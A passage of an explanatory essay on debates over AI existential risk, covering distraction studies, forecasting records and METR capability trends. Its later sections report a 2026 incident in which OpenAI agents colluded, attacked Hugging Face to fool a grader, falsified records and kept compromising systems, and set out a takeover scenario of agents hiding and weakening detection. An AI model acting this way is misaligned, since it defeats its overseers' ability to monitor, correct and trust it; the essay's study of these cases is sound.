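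Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Torres's definition makes the mistake easy because it counts anyone "linked to" more than one of the seven ideas as a TESCREAList. A woman who posts on LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities would qualify, even if she has no wish to live past ninety or leave Earth.

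Torres thinks the bundle is dangerous because astronomical numbers of future people can seem to justify almost any sacrifice now. There is some evidence for this. When asked how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild, since they would still have "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Brennan also objects that Torres, who favours a moratorium on AI research, does not explain how anyone would enforce it without the threat of force.

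Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever their views on longtermism. This seems right, since a person who believes there is a 10% chance of everybody dying within a decade can be alarmed without giving any weight to future generations.

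The ideology's roots in eugenics are weak evidence against the pessimists' argument. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which scientists still use every day. His influence is a better reason to ask whom the builders of AI are likely to overlook. It is also unclear how much of the race to build AGI the ideology explains. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't share it, and Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, which might be a sufficient motive.

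### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

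The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
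|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses. Only one of the seven results fits what the critics would predict. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the p-value was slightly above 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Participants rated immediate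 harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But a participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a parliament that spends a day on one can't spend that day on the other. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a little reading, while the critics are mostly complaining about years of coverage and where the money goes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

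### Laws and money

The claim that institutions are being distracted is harder to test. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argues that technology companies' support for ethics centres and safety tests is almost always meant as a substitute for legislation. His main example is British prime minister Rishi Sunak's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which launched an institute to test models. Helfrich complained at the time that the summit was about existential risk, and people who shared her view organised an "AI Fringe" around it to discuss workers and communities.

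Mulgan may be right that the institute took the place of a law. But to blame fear of extinction, one would have to show that Britain would otherwise have passed one, and governments that dislike regulating business also put it off for other reasons. The people Mulgan accuses include Mark Zuckerberg, who is not a doomer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same doubt about causation at each link in the argument. Talk of extinction and investment in AI may have risen together without one causing the other, and executives might dominate policy discussions anyway. The paper also mentions agreements that OpenAI used to restrict discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be odd if the company were using talk of catastrophe as a distraction.

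Pessimists usually reply that people can worry about both kinds of harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked why we shouldn't, after a Nature editorial had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Gilardi agrees that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich. This reply is convincing about concern but incomplete about budgets, because some remedies help with only one kind of harm. Better pay for Kenyan data workers, for example, won't help align a superintelligence. Other measures would help with both. A limit on enormous training runs, which pessimists want for safety, would also reduce some of the electricity use that worries Hao.

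### How the critics answered the September 2026 warnings

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, critics focused on AI's present harms were unimpressed. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic announcements a proven way to build market hype and influence regulation. She also thought they terrorised people. After she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, anxious readers sent her many messages. She wanted attention to go to pollution, disinformation and apps that make fake nude pictures.

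Two days later, Lennard (2026) wrote in The Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid the known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

Others attacked the credentials of the people giving the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises broadcasters for greeting insiders with awe and putting critics in a "sceptics box". It quotes Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) used the word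 "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises the power of the thing it criticises.

The hype explanation fits the facts poorly. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and by November he had pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Lennard's own argument is more careful because it doesn't depend on what the executives believe, since even a sincere warning can be convenient. But a convenient warning can also be true, so showing who benefits from it doesn't settle whether to heed it.

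### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species, and would instead treat it like other powerful, general-purpose technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean trivial. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to handle it.

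The prediction rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, divides this process into four stages, using software as the example. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users learn to make simple apps with it, and eventually organisations and habits adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model removes few of them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

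The two returned to the argument in a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, warning readers not to confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, by placing limits outside the system that it cannot remove by redesigning itself. They wrote that this did not seem particularly hard and required no scientific breakthrough. That looks too confident now that agents OpenAI had meant to confine have broken into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that one company's failure doesn't prove that confinement is impossible, but OpenAI was among the most experienced AI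 companies in the world.

Since no control is perfect, they also want resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harms and adapt to them. In May 2026 they defended this view against Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepted their economic argument. Growth was about average, American unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing. But he thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some models.

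Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, replied that they had always argued separately about jobs and about misuse. A hospital needs years to reorganise around a new tool, but an attacker doesn't have to reorganise, so slow adoption gives no protection against attackers. The danger depends on whether a new ability helps attack or defence more. They generally oppose extraordinary measures because these restrict people who have done no harm, respond to dangers that may never appear and often bypass democratic procedure. They add that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading was enormously expensive even though the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and they see no such physical bottleneck in AI.

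Soares would say that advanced chips are the bottleneck, and he is right about training the leading models. Kapoor and Narayanan have the stronger case about what happens after that training, because rivals can match a leading model within months and anyone can download an open-weight model.

### How far off is AGI now?

In 2025 Hao cited a survey in which about 75% of long-standing researchers not paid by the industry doubted that AI was on the path to AGI, and she called AGI unlikely and far off. That view is much harder to defend after the autumn of 2026. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing on each. He reported in *AI #196* that in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the fictional Sable was able to prove.

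Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The same blogger finds that AI still writes remarkably badly, and in November he was unsure whether superintelligent AI researchers would arrive within a year. So these results don't establish that AGI is here, but they do remove the easiest reason for calling it a fantasy, and with it much of the case for treating talk of extinction as a distraction. The complaints about data workers and power stations are unaffected or stronger, since faster progress means more data work and more power stations.

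Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect even rapidly improving AI to have slow effects. An AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, without changing how hospitals are run. One critic, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that the advanced systems they envisage would already be nearly AGI, and that it is strange to call these normal. The objection is partly about wording, but their position can be tested only against figures on jobs, growth and use, which change slowly.

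The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is weaker on AI that improves AI. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan thought researchers were nowhere close to this, and admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By May 2026 they were more impressed by AI agents. Google had announced that a team of agents built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had published neither it nor the code, but they counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods. AI companies also face fewer of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, such as retraining hospital staff or waiting for a regulator, so they can use a new model in their own research the day it works.

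## Where the sides disagree and what the evidence shows

People who argue about whether AI could wipe out humanity mostly agree on what AI can do today, and nearly all of them think extinction would be terrible. They disagree about what will happen next and about what causes what. Researchers have concluded this both by analysing podcast interviews and by having the two sides argue for eight weeks.

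### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses conversations from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where scientists and technology executives talk for two or three hours at a time. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises supporting them. One model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic did each task separately, and a model from OpenAI compared their answers and made the final choice. This process produced 1,943 conclusions.

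The models classified each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition. For example, "Superintelligence will arrive gradually" is a forecast, and "making AI better also makes it safer" is a causal claim. If an argument needed a premise the guest had not stated, the models added it.

On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged that one speaker could not consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers then used the models to identify the conflicting premises, counting a conflict as a root disagreement if it did not depend on another one.

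Speakers state many more facts than forecasts, so a simple count of conflicts would be misleading. The researchers therefore calculated how often each kind of conflict would occur if conflicts were proportional to each kind's share of the premises.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
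| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the small remainder concerns definitions. The method does not produce this pattern for every subject. On AI companions, values and definitions caused more of the conflict than expected, but there were too few conclusions to be sure.

One of the pairs consists of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares controlling a superintelligence for ever to building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven conflicts between them, three of which they counted as roots:

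- LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves.
- LeCun thinks good AI systems can defeat rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster leaves no second chance.
- LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, while Yampolskiy denies that this history applies to disasters nobody survives.

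The last two disagreements are nearly the same, because Yampolskiy's position in both rests on the premise that there is no second chance. The models also classed the last one as a dispute about facts, but the two men could agree on the whole history of technology and still differ over whether it applies to AI. The models treated the question of whether engineers can reliably make AI obey as a consequence of the disagreement about speed. That is doubtful too, since someone can expect slow progress and still think nobody will learn to control AI. The percentages depend on many judgements like these.

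Two doctoral students checked whether the models had represented the speakers fairly in 200 of the extracted arguments, and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check whether the models had classified the conflicts correctly. Each conclusion also appears in dozens of pairs, so the large number of pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. After allowing for this repetition, the researchers estimated the excess of causal disagreements at 6 to 17 percentage points. Guests on a technology podcast don't represent everyone who argues about AI, and a show with more present-harm critics might have produced more conflict over values.

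### An eight-week attempt to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. Eleven were specialists worried about catastrophe, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

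The worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of the people who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred those that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the median pair of opponents' 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points. Evidence that would sway one group often would not sway the other. The worried group's other leading cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics'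 were about lethal technologies and AI that sought power harmfully.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups also thought there was roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

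The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion was unlikely to settle which starting point was the better guide to AI.

The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the project began soon after GPT-4 came out. But the sceptics also said they would be swayed by real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities rather than by more theory. Several events since then bear on that, and on the three questions that most divide the sides: how far and fast AI's abilities will grow, whether AI systems will acquire aims that people cannot correct, and whether people can repair the failures.

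### How far and how fast will AI's abilities grow?

One reader of the institute's summary thought the superforecasters' refusal to budge was strong evidence against the pessimists, since they had earned their name by predicting well. Their record on AI has been poor, however. In 2022 the institute had run a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

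| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk. These results weaken the argument for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their general skill, but they don't show that the pessimists are right about extinction.

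People who expected rapid AI progress made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, helped score a survey in which 421 people had predicted that year's developments. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better than people would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The group overestimated the result on a test of software repairs, predicting 88% when it was 80.9%, and underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when it was 82%.

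They did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2%, about three times the real share. No comparable group of sceptics took part, so the survey can't show that pessimists forecast better than sceptics.

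By late 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved other open problems, which were much greater achievements than a gold medal at a mathematics competition for schoolchildren. People who expected AI to stall just below the level of the best humans were wrong about mathematics. The two sides still disagree about work that is harder to check, and about whether AI will speed up its own development.

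Both sides often cite METR's chart of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

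METR first estimated that the time horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put recent growth at tenfold a year. At the slower rate, GPT-5's 3-hour horizon would grow to about 108 hours after three years, or less than three working weeks. At the faster rate, it would grow to 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work.

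The data don't justify much confidence in either projection. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had done only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the other times are estimates. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a model that fails half the time is unreliable and that the chart covers only software. He is right on both points, but a model that fails half the time can still be very useful, or dangerous, if it can try again.

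*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. It found that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam concluded that real work is messier than the benchmarks.

METR, however, investigated Anthropic that autumn and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi calculated that this put events several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He noted that METR's team had not expected such a large effect. Anthropic removed the analysis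 of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

Both findings could be correct. Models may be improving quickly on well-defined tests but more slowly on untidy projects, and AI can help a company a lot even if it can't manage a whole project. An earlier METR experiment shows how limited that help could be. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped it up by only a further 1% and 1.5%, while people had needed about $2,500 for each percentage point. More capable models have come out since.

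Doubling the speed of research also does not show that a runaway acceleration has begun. Suppose experiments take up half of all research time and AI makes everything else instantaneous. Research would then go twice as fast, and smarter AI could speed it up further only by shortening the experiments. If research speeds up to four or eight times the old rate without a matching increase in chips, the pessimists' forecast will look much stronger. If it stays near double the old rate while AI takes over more of the work, something other than thinking is limiting research.

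The tournament's next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

### Do AI systems acquire aims that people cannot correct?

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what its agents had done in July 2026. The researchers published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

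OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking problems, and each agent was supposed to work alone. By mistake, many of the problems had no legitimate solution. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they could produce the correct answer to any problem in the test. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers they already had would have passed.

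Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. The investigators found entries that agents had falsified in about 7% of the records they examined, though these falsifications were small and easy to spot.

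The agents also showed some restraint. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the grader. LessWrong readers who discussed the investigation singled out an agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. They also praised one of the leading attackers for vetoing a plan to trick people.

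Many pessimists thought the Hugging Face incident confirmed their theory. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted". Sceptics said the agents had been too obedient. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents were serving a goal people had given them and had none of their own. The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes such short-sighted, preset objectives from the goals of evolved creatures, which have a stake in their own survival. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode quotes the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who warned against talk of "rogue AI" because the models had not developed their own agenda.

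The sceptics are right that nobody found an agent that wanted freedom or power for its own sake. Agents that volunteer to end their own runs do not appear to have a survival instinct. But in the pessimists' argument, survival is only a means to a goal, and these agents served their goal better by ending the run. "Obedience" is also an odd word for what happened. If parents tell a student to pass an exam and he breaks into the examiners' office, he is pursuing the goal they gave him, but they would not call him obedient.

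In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the design of the system. He argues that long unsupervised runs will naturally go wrong because each agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. He adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that science fiction in the training data can make the model sound like a plotting machine. He first described the group of agents as one large job divided into parts, but corrected this on 1 September, explaining that OpenAI had launched many hundreds of agents independently.

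Newport's warning is a good reason to be careful with the agents' more dramatic remarks about the "collective". It matters less for judging what they did, because the attack happened and the falsified records exist whatever the remarks meant. His preferred design, in which a person works alongside the model, would probably have prevented the incident, but companies would lose much of what they want from agents, which is unsupervised work.

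None of this rules out that people could have corrected the agents' behaviour. Agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. Social Europe reports that OpenAI's staff wiped the channels before the July test, but training had reinforced the behaviour and the agents built new ones. But most of the activity came from an unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, according to a passage from the company's report that a reader quoted beneath Newport's article. OpenAI has since deactivated the model, and if those training choices caused the trouble, it can make different ones.

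OpenAI's choices are probably not the whole explanation, because other companies have had similar incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from closed environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

Anthropic's own experiments offer evidence for both sides. A test model behaved worse when it believed it was unobserved, but researchers could correct the misbehaviour that followed cheating once they had found it. The worry is that researchers will miss other such tendencies, or that corrected ones will return in a more capable model.

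The break-in is close to the kind of demonstration that the sceptics of 2023 said would shift their views. It falls short of the crux they agreed on, because nobody showed that the agents could copy themselves and survive a determined effort to shut them down. But it should make sceptics think it more likely that training can produce harmful behaviour on a large scale.

METR wants companies to record such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate what drove the worst ones and how it arose in training. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the origins of the behaviour and they had no access to the main model. A more decisive test would be to train similar models with and without rewards for persistence, then compare them in situations they did not identify as tests. There would be good evidence for the sceptics' view that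 the behaviour is an ordinary engineering fault if it disappeared and did not return in later, stronger models, and for the pessimists' view that companies do not know what their training instils if it kept returning in new forms.

### Can people repair the failures?

The July incident went partly as LeCun would expect, in that a system failed and people noticed and began to fix it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring.

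According to Social Europe, more than two months passed before anyone discovered, largely by accident, what the agents had been doing. The agents also continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after losing access to Hugging Face. Unlike the jet engines in LeCun's comparison, which do not hide their faults, these agents had been researching ways to falsify the records that engineers would use to find out what went wrong.

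The investigation depended on AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long records, far more than three people could read. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to run GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in. They found that the model was often unreliable. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second AI agent they used as a check suggested that the first account might have been too harsh. They saw no sign of deliberate lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

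Some readers on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set the scope of the investigation and could remove passages from the report. The investigators said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that they had been wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. These are reasons to expect the published account to be incomplete, but not to doubt its main findings, since those are embarrassing for OpenAI.

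Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion than the one in their joint report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had in mind the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how deceptive they had become.

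In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents at an AI company first establish a hidden group that keeps running on the company's computers. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control how it develops AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same AI systems. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by that date, but she doubted that people would get another warning as clear, because the July agents were trying to fool a grader and later ones might concentrate on fooling people.

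"More than 50% of the way" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. The later steps also require different things from the first. Hiding on a company's computers takes technical skill, but gaining control of an army requires many people to hand over power and fail to take it back. A sceptic can reasonably expect somebody to intervene.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the chances to intervene are independent. Suppose people have five chances to stop the agents, and each has a 50% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the agents get past all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But if all five rely on the same monitoring system, and the agents have a 50% chance of having corrupted it, they may get through about half the time. This is why tampering with records worries pessimists so much, even though the tampering in July was crude.

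People also disagree about what to fix. Cotra told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that concentrating only on securing test environments was a "losing battle". Newport is sceptical about rogue AI, but his remedy goes further than better security. He wants companies to stop running such agents altogether, and regulators to hold those companies strictly liable for the damage.

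Ordinary incidents can provide some of the evidence needed to settle the matter, especially how long misbehaviour goes undiscovered. LeCun's confidence in gradual repair will look well founded if companies begin to find such problems within hours, even as their models become more capable, but not if discoveries continue to take months and depend on luck. Companies could also plant misbehaving agents among their own and see whether the monitors catch them. But this evidence would not answer MIRI's objection that tests on weaker systems may not show how one able to take over would behave.

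## The 2023 dispute at OpenAI and how it spread the labels

A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 made "boomer" and "doomer" a familiar pair. The dispute had less to do with the danger of AI than the first reports suggested.

At the time, OpenAI's non-profit board was responsible for ensuring that AGI benefited all of humanity, and it controlled a company that sold AI products and had raised more than $10 billion from Microsoft. Four directors decided to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They told Altman in a video meeting on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) publicly gave only one reason, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

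Investors and staff spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, and on Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had appointed to replace Altman on Friday, signed first, and Sutskever signed too. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

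### How the press explained it

The directors did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, so journalists looked for a reason. Within a day, Fortune's *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) reported a leading theory that OpenAI's charitable origins had clashed with its commercial success, and that this clash overlapped with a split in the industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers". The theory had some basis, since a person with direct knowledge had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board disagreed about the pace of development, how to sell products and how to reduce potential harms.

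Fortune drew its camps loosely. Its accelerationists included an economist who expected AI to make work twice as efficient within a decade, but that forecast doesn't express a wish to develop AI faster. It named Elon Musk as the foremost doomer, although he had started an AI company that year. It put Altman with the accelerationists because he had called AI a great leap forward and compared it to the computer in *Star Trek*, which many pessimists also hope for.

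The Economist published its article on 19 November and later updated it to cover Monday's events. It called the reasons for the dismissal unclear but presented the events as the most dramatic sign yet of a wider divide in Silicon Valley. It defined doomers as people who believe that unchecked AI poses an existential risk and therefore want stricter regulation, and boomers as people who play down fears of an apocalypse and stress how much AI could speed up progress. The magazine linked the doomers to effective altruism and counted Dario Amodei among them. It linked the boomers to effective accelerationism, led by Marc Andreessen, and said that Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng appeared to sympathise with it. Altman seemed to sympathise with both groups, since he called for "guardrails" while launching ever more powerful models.

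The link to effective accelerationism doesn't fit everyone on the list. LeCun and Ng had argued for lighter regulation, but a person can do that simply because he thinks the danger is small. Taken literally, The Economist's definitions also make Altman a doomer, because in May 2023 he had told Congress that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", asked for regulation and signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Yet people who used the labels to explain his dismissal nearly always cast him as a boomer, because they were thinking about how fast he built AI, which neither definition mentions.

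The Economist also suggested that business interests lay behind the philosophy. In its account, doomers were companies that had moved early, had more money and kept their models proprietary. Boomers were more often smaller firms catching up, and they preferred open-source models. Strict rules would help the leaders if the rules made open models harder to publish, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 might eventually do. Venture capitalists might favour open models because the start-ups they backed could use them to catch up. A leaked memo by Google insiders had concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against open-source competitors.

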